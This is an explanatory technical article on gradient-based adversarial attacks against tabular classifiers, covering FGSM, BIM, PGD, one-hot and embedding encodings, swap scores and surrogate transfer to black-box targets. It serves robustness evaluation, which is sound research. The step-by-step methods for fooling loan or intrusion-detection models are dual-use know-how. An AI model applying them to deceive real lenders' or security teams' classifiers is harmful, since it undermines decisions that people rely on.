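# Gradient attacks on tabular models with categorical features, and their transfer from surrogate models to black-box targets

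## Background: tabular classifiers and the three gradient attacks

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each row of a table to a class. It might predict whether a loan applicant will repay, or whether a network connection is hostile. Lenders, hospitals and security teams rely on such models, so it matters how easily a small change to a row can make the model misclassify it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only a little, to cause such an error. Researchers make them to measure how robust a model is.

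The best-known methods for making adversarial examples follow the gradient of the model's loss, a list of numbers measuring how fast the model's error grows as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) recur throughout the literature. All three come from image recognition, where every input is a pixel that can be made slightly brighter or darker. Tables also have categorical columns, such as occupation, whose values can't be changed slightly. Work on tables came later. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, credits Ballet and colleagues with first drawing attention to adversarial attacks on tabular data, in 2019.

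### A small loan table

Here is an invented table with two numerical and two categorical columns, plus the outcome that the classifier has to predict.

| Applicant | Income | Loan amount | Occupation | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | 10,000 | engineer | home repair | repaid |
| B | 50,000 | 15,000 | nurse | car | repaid |
| C | 30,000 | 20,000 | driver | debt consolidation | defaulted |

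A categorical feature is a column whose value is one of a finite set of unordered options. In the loan table, the categorical features are occupation, with four options (clerk, driver, engineer, nurse), and purpose, with three (car, debt consolidation, home repair). *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) writes a row as a pair x = (x_cat, x_num), where x_cat holds one option from each categorical column and x_num is a vector of real numbers. For the loan table, each part has two entries.

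A model can only compute with numbers, so both parts need preparation. For numerical columns, the usual choice is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If incomes average 50,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, applicant C's income of 30,000 becomes −1.

There are three common ways to encode a category. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position of the chosen option and 0 elsewhere, so "driver" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and a whole loan row becomes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 numbers. An integer code gives each option a number, such as clerk 0, driver 1, engineer 2, nurse 3. This is compact, but it introduces a meaningless order and meaningless distances, such as placing nurse three times as far from clerk as driver is. An embedding replaces each option with a vector of real numbers that a neural network learns during training. Occupations that behave alike in the data can end up with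 similar embeddings.

### The loss, its gradient and the budget

Given a row x, the classifier outputs a probability for each class. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for the true class y is

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x).

The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input row to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per input number, and backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients in training) computes them all in one backward pass.

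An attack also needs a perturbation budget, which limits how far the altered row may lie from the original. Without a budget, an attacker could simply substitute a different row. The limit is usually a distance. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) uses four distances for table rows: L0 counts the entries that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest single change. If C's scaled income rises by 0.5 and the scaled loan amount falls by 0.2, L0 is 2, L1 is 0.7, L2 is about 0.54 and L-infinity is 0.5.

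L2 distance already suits categorical features poorly. Changing "driver" to "nurse" in one-hot code changes two positions by 1 each, so the L2 distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, as it is for any two different occupations. On the scale above, that is as large as a change of 28,000 in income.

### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM in December 2014:

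x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every input number moves by the same amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the size of the gradient entry.

Write the change as δ and the gradient at x as g. For small changes the loss is nearly a straight-line function of δ:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the δ that makes this as large as possible while no entry exceeds ε in size. This L-infinity budget limits each entry separately, so the attacker can choose each one independently. The term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Doing this for every entry gives the FGSM formula, and the estimated gain in loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. By the same argument, the best move under an L2 budget is in the direction of the gradient, and the best move under an L1 budget changes only the entry with the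 largest |gᵢ|. When the allowed moves are swaps of one category for another, the attacker can still use the linear estimate of the loss and only has to change how to search for the best allowed move.

Applicant C illustrates a step on a numerical feature. Suppose the model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability through an S-shaped curve, and C's weighted sum is 0.3. The model then correctly predicts default, with a probability of 0.574 and a loss of 0.554. If scaled income has a weight of −1.2, so that more income lowers the predicted risk, the slope of the loss along income is −1.2 × (0.574 − 1) = 0.511. The slope is positive, so FGSM raises income. With ε = 0.5, scaled income goes from −1 to −0.5, or from 30,000 to 40,000. The weighted sum drops to −0.3 and the probability of default to 0.426, so the model now predicts repayment. The loss rises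 to 0.854, slightly above the straight-line estimate of 0.810, because the true curve bends upward.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows. On a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They explain that many tiny changes add up. If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the weighted sum can shift by εmn. The loan table has only nine inputs, far fewer than a photograph, so an attack on it may need larger individual changes to get the same effect.

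### BIM and PGD: many steps

The gradient at the original row is only a local guide. Once the row has moved, the slope may have changed, and one large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split the step up. Their BIM starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

with a step size α smaller than ε. Clip pulls any entry that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps pixels within their legal range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step. In a test on 50,000 photographs BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM did as long as ε stayed below 48 levels. No such method guarantees a misclassification, as they also stress.

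PGD got its current role from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They start from a general set S of allowed changes and treat the attack as a maximisation of the loss over that set. FGSM is then a one-step attempt at the maximisation. PGD is a longer one:

x₀ = a random allowed point, xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where Π, the projection, replaces a point outside the allowed set by the nearest point inside it. When the allowed set is an L-infinity box, projecting and clipping are the same operation, so the random start is all that separates PGD from BIM. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, describe BIM as a special case of PGD for much the same reason. The general projection earns its keep when S has another shape, as it does once categories come in.

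On applicant C's income, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, BIM goes from −1 to −0.8, then −0.6, then −0.4, which Clip changes to −0.5. PGD might start at −1.3 and rise in steps of 0.2 to −0.5. With one column and a loss that only rises in one direction, all three attacks end at the same value. Their results differ when several columns interact and the sign of a gradient entry changes between steps.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's random start matters by running the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which is why PGD became the standard test. Their evidence comes from two image collections, so it is weak evidence about loss surfaces for tabular data.

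### Access and the counting of successes

All three attacks need the model's gradient, so they require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. In a grey-box setting, the attacker has only partial knowledge, such as the training data. The model under attack, called the target, is a black box when its parameters and gradients are hidden and the attacker sees at most its outputs.

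Gradient attacks can still be used against a black-box target through a surrogate, a second model whose gradients are available. The attacker trains or obtains the surrogate, uses it to compute the altered row, and submits that row to the target. If the target also misclassifies the row, the attack has transferred. For example, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, ran a 50-step variant of PGD on a small neural network that imitated the target's output probabilities, then submitted the altered rows to the target. They capped the change in each scaled column at values from 0.05 to 0.5, so the step in the income example is near the top of their range.

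The attack success rate is the share of altered rows that the model misclassifies, while robust accuracy is the share of attacked rows that it still classifies correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two add up to 1 only if the attack starts from rows that the model classified correctly. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 rows right and an attack flips 600 of those, the success rate among the 900 is 67%, but robust accuracy over all 1,000 rows is 30%. They also define a rate for transfer, which is the share of altered rows misclassified by the surrogate that the target also misclassifies.

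Studies also differ in which rows they count. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) computes robust accuracy on the positive class alone. A random forest in that study gets only 49.3% of those rows right on one medical dataset before any attack, so a robust accuracy of 45% there would mean the attack did little damage. In *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), an altered row that breaks the table's rules counts as a failed attack, and therefore as correctly classified. A high robust accuracy can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack often fails to produce valid rows, which are rows that could occur in the real table.

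### The recurring models and datasets

The same eight models appear in much of this work. Several are transformers, which are networks built around a mechanism called attention that learns how much weight to give each part of the input.

- TabNet processes a row in several steps and uses attention to select the columns for each step.
- TabTransformer uses attention to turn the embeddings of categories into new ones that depend on the row's other categories.
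- RLN (regularization learning network) learns how strongly to penalise its own weights, which leaves a very sparse network.
- STG (stochastic gates) learns random on-off gates that select columns.
- VIME first trains an encoder to detect and restore corrupted entries, then uses it for classification.
- XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes labelled rows as context and predicts new rows from them without further training.
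- TabICL does the same, but compresses each row into a single vector before it compares rows, which makes large tables cheaper.

XGBoost is the only one of the eight classifiers without usable gradients. It is a tree ensemble, so its output is constant between the thresholds at which the trees split, and its gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere.

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models. Such a model maps a test row and the entire labelled training set to class probabilities (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, *TabICLv2*, 2026). The original *TabICL* (2025) chains three transformers, and the last one predicts all test labels in a single forward pass. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), foundation models have overtaken gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks, and the newest TabPFN accepts a million rows and 6,000 features. The attack studies tested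 older versions of TabPFN. Djilani and colleagues used version 2, which is limited to 10,000 rows and 500 features, and Nassiri and colleagues used version 2.5.

Five public datasets supply many of the measurements. The figures for all but Adult come from Simonetto and colleagues.

| Dataset | One row describes | To predict | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | a person in the 1994 US census | income above 50,000 dollars | 48,842 | 14 |
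| LCLD | a loan from Lending Club, a lending platform | whether the lender wrote it off | 1,220,092 | 28 |
| URL | a web address | phishing | 11,430 | 63 |
| WIDS | a patient in intensive care | survival | 91,713 | 186 |
| CTU | traffic on a university network | botnet activity | 198,128 | 756 |

The appendix of the same benchmark lists 47 features for LCLD instead of 28, so results on "LCLD" may not always refer to the same table. Only about 0.7% of CTU's rows are botnet traffic, so a model that never raised an alarm would score above 99% accuracy. The columns in CTU and URL are mostly counts, lengths and traffic volumes. Categorical columns such as occupation or loan purpose play a larger part in Adult and LCLD, so results on those two datasets are most relevant to swaps between categories.

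## What goes wrong when the attacks are applied to categories unchanged

FGSM, BIM and PGD work on any list of numbers, so they run on one-hot columns without adaptation, but the output is usually not a valid row of the table. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a malware detector that classifies programs by their calls to the operating system. Unlike a pixel's colour, a call that writes a file cannot be changed slightly. The attacker could replace it with a call that reads a file or one that writes to the system registry, but neither is clearly the smaller change.

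### A sign step on a one-hot vector

Applicant C in the loan table wants to consolidate debts. With the options in the order car, debt consolidation, home repair, C's purpose is encoded as (0, 1, 0). Suppose the gradient of the loss on these three entries is (0.9, −0.2, 0.1). An FGSM step of 0.1 then gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). These entries add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the vector doesn't represent any loan purpose. Rounding, which here means setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, turns it back into (0, 1, 0), so the attack leaves this column unchanged.

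For a general step size ε, the result is (ε, 1 − ε, ε), so the largest entry changes only when ε exceeds 0.5. A step of 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), a tie between car and home repair, although the gradient is nine times as large for car. The tie occurs because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Software that breaks ties by position would choose car because it comes first in the alphabet.

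Other gradients never produce a swap. If the gradient is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), all three entries rise by ε to give (ε, 1 + ε, ε), and debt consolidation stays ahead by 1 at any step size. Yet the loss increases much faster with the car entry than with the debt consolidation entry, which suggests that swapping to car would help the attacker.

Taking more steps doesn't help BIM or PGD if the L-infinity budget ε is too small. With ε below 0.5, the original category's value stays above 0.5 and every other category's value stays below it, so rounding always restores the original category. The same is true of any attack within that budget.

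The unrounded vector can still fool the model, which makes success rates hard to interpret. Suppose an occupation column has 41 options and the gradient is positive for 20 of the alternatives. A step of 0.1 adds 0.1 to each, so the model receives 0.9 of the original occupation plus a total of 2 spread over twenty others. These small changes add up as they do across pixels, but their combined effect disappears when the row is rounded.

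An early fix made it easier for the attack to change a category. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) updates the one-hot entries with the gradient during the attack. Afterward, if the second-highest entry of a categorical feature is above a set threshold, it becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The output is always a definite category. However, with a threshold of, say, 0.3, this final change moves the row much farther than the gradient steps did, to a point where the attack has not computed the loss.

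### Distances between categories

Swapping one one-hot category for another always has an L2 length of 1.41. The nearest point at which rounding could give either category is halfway between them. For (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), that point is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is 0.71 from the original.

Flipping a prediction through a numerical column takes a much smaller change. Applicant C's weighted sum was 0.3 and scaled income had a weight of −1.2, so raising scaled income by 0.25, or 5,000 in income, brings the sum to 0, where the model gives both outcomes equal probability. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can therefore flip the prediction by raising income but can't change a single category.

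A larger budget also allows larger changes to the numerical columns. If these run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget above 0.5 lets every one of them move by half its range in the same attack. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He and colleagues point out that an attack must either severely restrict categorical changes or allow disproportionately large perturbations.

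### Integer codes invent an order

Integer codes avoid the one-hot problem, but gradients then follow the codes' meaningless order. If clerk is coded 0, driver 1, engineer 2 and nurse 3, a positive gradient pushes a driver towards engineer and a negative one towards clerk. If the lender renamed "nurse" to "district nurse" and recoded the column alphabetically, district nurse would come just before driver, and a negative gradient would push a driver towards district nurse instead of clerk.

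Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked codes of this kind in UNSW-NB15, a network-traffic dataset with three text columns for protocol, service and connection state. They gave each text value an integer, standardised these columns along with the numerical ones, and let the attack change each column by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They imposed no validity rules, so an altered protocol value can fall between the integers for two unrelated protocols.

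Researchers have never settled on one encoding. *TabAttackBench* lists six earlier papers on tabular attacks. It reports that one dropped the categorical columns, one used integer codes, and two used one-hot codes with an L2 distance. The other two instead cut the numerical columns into discrete bins.

### When PGD is weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarey also found that PGD did less damage than FGSM, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. This result has more to do with step size than with categories. They attacked a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, at ten budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. They then varied the step size while keeping the number of steps at ten. The table gives their results on UNSW-NB15, where a lower average accuracy means a stronger attack. The middle column is ten times the step size.

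| Attack | Farthest an entry can move | Accuracy averaged over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget, up to 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50, cut to the budget | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00, cut to the budget | 0.674 |

In Rajhans and Khawarey's experiments, PGD takes ten steps of 0.01, which add up to only 0.10. At the six budgets above 0.10, PGD therefore couldn't use its full budget, while FGSM used all of it in one step. They treat the ten steps as enough to use the whole 0.30, and instead blame the projection, which they think holds PGD back at small budgets. The short steps are a simpler explanation, and they fit the result that PGD overtakes FGSM once its steps can cover the full budget. The problem isn't specific to standardised tables, as they suggest it is,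 because the same settings would weaken PGD on images. Their remedy, setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, is still sound.

Other results fit this reading. He and colleagues used that rule in their benchmark, and FGSM, BIM and PGD had nearly identical success curves on several purely numerical datasets. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports identical figures for FGSM and PGD on logistic regression. On a small MLP at the strongest setting, the AUC (a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.7321 under FGSM and 0.7314 under PGD.

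Steps can also be too large. Against FT-Transformer, a network that turns every column into an embedding, He and colleagues saw BIM's success rate on one dataset fall from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. The drop went away when they cut the step from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

The same calculation is more restrictive for categories, because an entry has to move by more than 0.5 before the category can change. Ten steps of 0.01 move an entry by at most 0.1, so they can never change a category, whatever the budget.

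### What the attacks changed in TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, gives the most detailed counts of altered columns. It tests five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. Three of the attacks are FGSM, BIM and PGD. The fourth, DeepFool, treats the decision boundary as flat and steps straight towards it. The fifth, the Carlini–Wagner attack, minimises the distance from the original input and a misclassification term together. The models are logistic regression, an MLP, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer.

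Only three of the datasets have categorical columns. Adult has eight, which become 99 one-hot entries alongside 6 numerical columns. COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants, also has eight, which become 50 entries. Electricity, which covers price changes on a power market, has one, which becomes 7 entries. He et al. scaled the numerical columns to run from 0 to 1 and counted each one-hot entry as a separate feature, so their percentages refer to entries that changed by any amount, not to categories that changed.

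| Attack | Model | One-hot entries altered |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM | three neural networks | 0–1% |
| FGSM, BIM | logistic regression | 40–52% |
| PGD | all four | about 50% |
| DeepFool | three neural networks | 0–0.4% |

FGSM and BIM altered 72–99% of the numerical columns in attacks on the neural networks. The journal version of the benchmark, also by He and colleagues, opens with an example of the same pattern from a German credit dataset. The attack changes the loan's duration from 24 to 31.3 months, the amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. All five categories stay the same, and the prediction changes from no default to default.

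He and colleagues interpret the counts as showing that the attacks are biased towards numerical columns. That can't be quite right for FGSM, which moves every entry with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. If FGSM changed almost no one-hot entries, their gradients were probably zero. The most likely reason is that the networks convert the one-hot vector back into an option number to look up an embedding, a step that passes no gradient back to the vector.

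Logistic regression has a separate weight for each one-hot entry, so its gradient is rarely zero, and FGSM with no limit on values would alter nearly all the entries. But image attacks usually keep every value inside the legal pixel range, here 0 to 1, so an entry at 0 can only rise and an entry at 1 can only fall. Under that rule FGSM alters only about half of the entries, because for the rest the step would push the value out of the range.

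PGD's 50% has a similar explanation. He et al. attribute it to PGD's projection, but BIM clips to the same box and doesn't show the effect. The remaining difference is PGD's random start, which shifts every entry up or down by a random amount. Clipping to the legal range undoes about half of these shifts, so the result is 50% on any model and dataset, regardless of the gradient.

The reported distances support this. On Adult, PGD moved rows an L2 distance of 4.42 when attacking the MLP. He and colleagues give 0.3 as the standard budget, but changing 105 entries by at most 0.3 each can't move a row more than 3.07. Their appendix lists a budget of 1 as the best setting for this pair. At that budget, the random start alone would move the one-hot entries a total L2 distance of about 4.1. So at least some of the measurements seem to use budgets larger than the standard one, and most of the distance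 is noise from the random start.

At the standard budget of 0.3, none of the altered entries could have rounded to a different category. DeepFool's rows on Adult were on average 0.30 to 0.41 from the originals, short of the 0.71 needed for a tie between categories. *TabAttackBench* provides good evidence that small changes to numerical columns fool these models, but very little evidence about how they would respond to a real change of occupation.

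### When nothing limits the one-hot columns

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested attacks with no constraints. Their tool, AURORA, runs attacks in two versions. The constrained version rounds at the end, setting the highest entry of each category to 1 and the others to 0. The unconstrained version leaves the output as it is. The target, a CatBoost tree ensemble, classified 1,000 rows of network traffic using two numerical columns and two categorical ones, protocol and connection state.

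Without constraints, HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for connection state. This attack uses no gradients from the model. It queries the model for predicted labels and uses them to move along the decision boundary. FGSM, BIM and PGD would not produce such a large value under the budgets above, and they have no useful gradient to follow in a tree ensemble.

A likely source of the huge values is the column that counts bytes. If the software draws its starting points from one range for all columns, numbers of that size can appear in any column. They wouldn't disrupt the trees either, because a split that checks whether an entry exceeds 0.5 treats 247,739 exactly like 1.

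The unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of predictions and the constrained one 42.9%, so about half of the apparent success depended on skipping the rounding. AURORA also gives less weight to rows that are too far from the originals. The distance threshold, about 4 here, is the sum of 2 for each categorical column, because a swap changes two positions, and the medians of the scaled numerical columns. The unconstrained rows were at a distance of 147, so their weight was roughly 0.0014 and the 81.8% fell to 0.12%, while the constrained result stayed at 42.9%.

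This discount can also make a model look more robust than it is. On AURORA's scale from 0 to 100, CatBoost scored 83 against the unconstrained attacks, which counts as very robust, with a worst case of 73. Against the constrained attacks plus A2PM, a method that takes the categorical columns and their combinations as settings, it scored 65, with a worst case of 13. A2PM changed 89.2% of the predictions, and the discount did not lower that figure. The score of 83 is an example of the risk Silva and colleagues warn about, that a user who tests a fragile model with unsuitable attacks could mistake it for a robust one.

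### Outliers and the latent-space alternative

Even an altered row with valid categories may look unlike anything in the data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* examined this with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.5 on six datasets and three models. It measured how far each altered row lay from the centre of the training data using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how values vary together, and counted rows beyond a 95% cut-off as outliers.

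On Adult, 78–90% of the altered rows were outliers, compared with 100% on a phishing dataset with 29 categorical columns and 92–100% on Covertype, a forest dataset with mostly yes/no columns. Electricity and Pendigits, which together have one categorical column, had almost no outliers.

In *TabAttackBench*, every row FGSM produced on Higgs, a physics dataset with 28 numerical columns and no categories, was an outlier. This suggests that the outliers have a broader cause than categories. FGSM's sign step moves nearly every column at once and ignores the relations between them. The two studies define outliers differently. *TabAttackBench* measures distance in the original columns, while the later study uses a compressed representation and, going by its formula, a much more lenient cut-off.

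He and colleagues also base their proposed alternative on that compressed representation. They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a row into a short vector (16 numbers for Adult) and a decoder network rebuilds the row from it. The encoder uses embeddings for the categories, and the decoder outputs a probability for each option. The attack changes the short vector by gradient descent, with a penalty on the size of the change, until the decoded row fools the classifier. Picking the most probable option in each categorical column then gives definite categories.

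On the Adult dataset, the latent-space attack lowered the outlier rate to 9–17%, but it also lowered the success rate to 29–51%, compared with 77–96% for FGSM and PGD. The share of rows that were both successful and not outliers was 26–44% for the latent-space attack and 8–21% for the standard attacks. PGD applied to the same latent vectors still produced 51–79% outliers, so working in the latent space isn't enough by itself to keep the outlier rate low. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because He and colleagues judge outliers in the latent space of their own autoencoder.

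The latent-space attack depends on how well the autoencoder can rebuild a row. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 rows, the autoencoder restored the right category only 74% of the time without an attack. The latent-space attack fooled the models on 9–13% of those rows, while FGSM fooled them on 91–100%.

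## One step: using the gradient to score each possible replacement

An attacker can use the gradient to estimate how much replacing one category with another would raise the loss. Considering only these replacements avoids having to make small changes and round them afterwards. One gradient computation is enough to score every possible replacement in a table row.

### From a distance to a number of swaps

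Every swap of one category for another moves the one-hot vector the same distance, so the natural budget for this attack is a limit of k changed categorical columns. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) argues for counting changed columns in mixed tables, because differences in scale between columns distort other distance measures. On a dataset of Airbnb listings with many yes/no columns for amenities, its attacks changed an average of 5.28 columns per altered row, of which 4.33 were categorical.

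Counting changed columns treats all swaps as equally large, but they often aren't. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's status from employed to unemployed. This changes only one column, but a lender might rightly reject the altered application.

Suppose column j currently holds option a. Swapping a for b subtracts 1 from entry a of the column's one-hot vector and adds 1 to entry b. With this change, the straight-line estimate of the loss rises by

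sⱼ(b) = gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a),

where gⱼ(b) is the gradient entry for option b in column j. This is the swap score. It comes from work on text by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to decide which character of a news article to change.

If several columns change, the estimated gain is the sum of their swap scores, because each column has its own entries in the gradient. The attacker can therefore find the single best option for each column separately, rank the columns by their best scores, and make the top k swaps, leaving out any with a negative score. No other set of at most k swaps has a higher estimated loss.

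FGSM maximises the same estimate under its own budget, so the two methods are easy to combine. In a row with both kinds of column, an attack can apply an ordinary FGSM step to the numerical columns and the best k swaps to the categorical ones.

### An example with two columns

Suppose the loan table also includes each applicant's contract type. Applicant C has a fixed-term contract and wants to consolidate debts. The gradient for this applicant is as follows.

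| Column | Option | Gradient | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract type | fixed-term (current) | −0.3 | |
| | permanent | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | self-employed | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Purpose | debt consolidation (current) | 0.2 | |
| | car | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | home repair | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The largest gradient entry is 0.6, for car. But a swap to car also removes debt consolidation, which was adding to the loss, so the estimated gain is only 0.4. Changing the contract to permanent has an estimated gain of 0.8, with 0.5 from the new option and 0.3 from removing the old one. With k = 1, the attacker changes the contract type. With k = 2, the attacker also changes the purpose to car, for a total estimated gain of 1.2.

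Another reason not to compare raw gradient entries across columns is that they can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose we add 5 to a logistic regression model's weights for all three purposes and subtract 5 from its constant term. Every valid row has exactly one purpose, so every prediction stays the same. But the gradient entries for purpose all shift by the same amount, which can move the row's largest entry to a different column. The swap score is a difference within one column, so the shift cancels out.

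In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) found that such shifts are common in networks that read DNA, where each position is a categorical feature with four options. They measured the angle between the gradient at each position and the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that add up to 1. The angle exceeded 30 degrees at 20–40% of positions and 60 degrees at 5–15%. No data lie off the simplex, so training does little to control the model's behaviour there.

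They correct this by subtracting the column's mean gradient from each of its entries. In the loan example, the contract entries become −0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the purpose entries become −0.2, 0.2 and 0. A permanent contract now has the largest entry, and the swap scores don't change.

### The same score from embeddings

When an embedding lookup blocks the gradient to the one-hot vector, as it probably did in *TabAttackBench*, the attacker can take the gradient with respect to the embedding instead.

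Let e(a) be the embedding of the current option, e(b) that of a candidate, and h the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in use. The swap score is then

sⱼ(b) = h · (e(b) − e(a)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The two formulas agree because a lookup gives the same result as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient for one-hot entry b is then h · e(b).

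Suppose "driver" has the embedding (0.2, 0.5), "nurse" has (0.7, 0.1) and "clerk" has (0.3, 0.9), and the gradient at the driver embedding is (1.0, −0.5). Nurse differs from driver by (0.5, −0.4), so its score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Clerk differs by (0.1, 0.4) and scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the attacker would choose nurse.

This formula is also used outside tabular data. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) masks one word of a sentence and uses the formula to estimate how each possible replacement would change a text classifier's output. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token of a language model's answer contributes to a reward. One backward pass replaces a separate forward pass for every token.

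### When the estimate is exact

In logistic regression, the weighted sum of the inputs is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. Swapping one category for another changes the log-odds by exactly the difference between their weights, whatever the other columns contain, so a swap score computed on the log-odds is exact.

A score computed on the loss isn't exact, because the loss is a curved function of the log-odds. If applicant C's model is a logistic regression with a weighted sum of 0.3, as before, the gradients in the example imply the following changes.

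| Swap | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| purpose to car | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| contract to permanent | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| both | 1.20 | 2.04 |

The estimates are too low, but they rank the swaps correctly. For a given row, each swap's loss score is its log-odds score times the same factor, so the ranking is the same on either scale. The k swaps with the highest scores are the most damaging set of k swaps, just as FGSM finds the most damaging change to a logistic regression model under its own budget.

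### When the estimate misleads

This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. The straight-line estimate ignores the curvature of the loss, so its error grows roughly with the square of the step length. Halving ε in an image attack cuts the error to about a quarter and the estimated gain only to half. A categorical swap can't be shortened in this way, so the estimate relies on the slope at the current option holding all the way to the new one. There are no real rows between the two options to keep the model's behaviour regular.

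Saturation is another source of error. When a model is confident and right, its loss is almost flat. If C's weighted sum were 10, the loss would be about 0.00005, and a swap that lowered the sum by 12 would have a score of only 0.0005. The swap would actually flip the prediction and raise the loss to 2.13. Scoring swaps on the log-odds avoids this problem at the output, but similar flat regions occur inside a network. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. If such a unit's input is −0.1, its slope is zero, so the gradient misses the effect, through that unit, of a swap that would raise the input to 0.9 and switch the unit on.

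Swaps can also interact. A permanent contract may increase the effect of a high income on the model's output, or two swaps may act through the same part of the network, so the second adds little to the first. Adding their scores ignores these interactions, which is why stronger attacks choose several columns jointly.

Genomics researchers have measured this error by comparing the gradient's estimate for each single-letter change with the model's actual output after that change. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found that the estimates resembled the exact effects about as closely as the exact effects from different models resembled each other. This held across model architectures.

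Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, got less consistent results. They trained one network only to classify RNA as protein-coding or non-coding, and a second that also learned to translate it into protein. The second classified better, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911, but its gradients predicted the effects of single changes much less well. Valencia and Hendrix tried several gradient-based estimates, and the best one for the second network did substantially worse than the worst one for the first. Averaging the gradient over several points between the original option and the new one worked better than the one-point estimate.

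When they retrained the plain classifier from different random starts, the exact effects of swaps in one copy had a median correlation of only 0.53 with those in another. This suggests that agreement between models can be a weak standard for judging an estimate, because an estimate could match it and still rank many swaps wrongly.

### Checking the best candidates on the model

The usual remedy is to use the scores to make a shortlist. The attacker takes, say, the ten swaps with the highest scores, runs the ten altered rows through the model in one batch, and keeps the row with the highest actual loss. This corrects mistakes within the shortlist but can't recover a good swap that scored too low to be included, such as one that would switch on an inactive unit.

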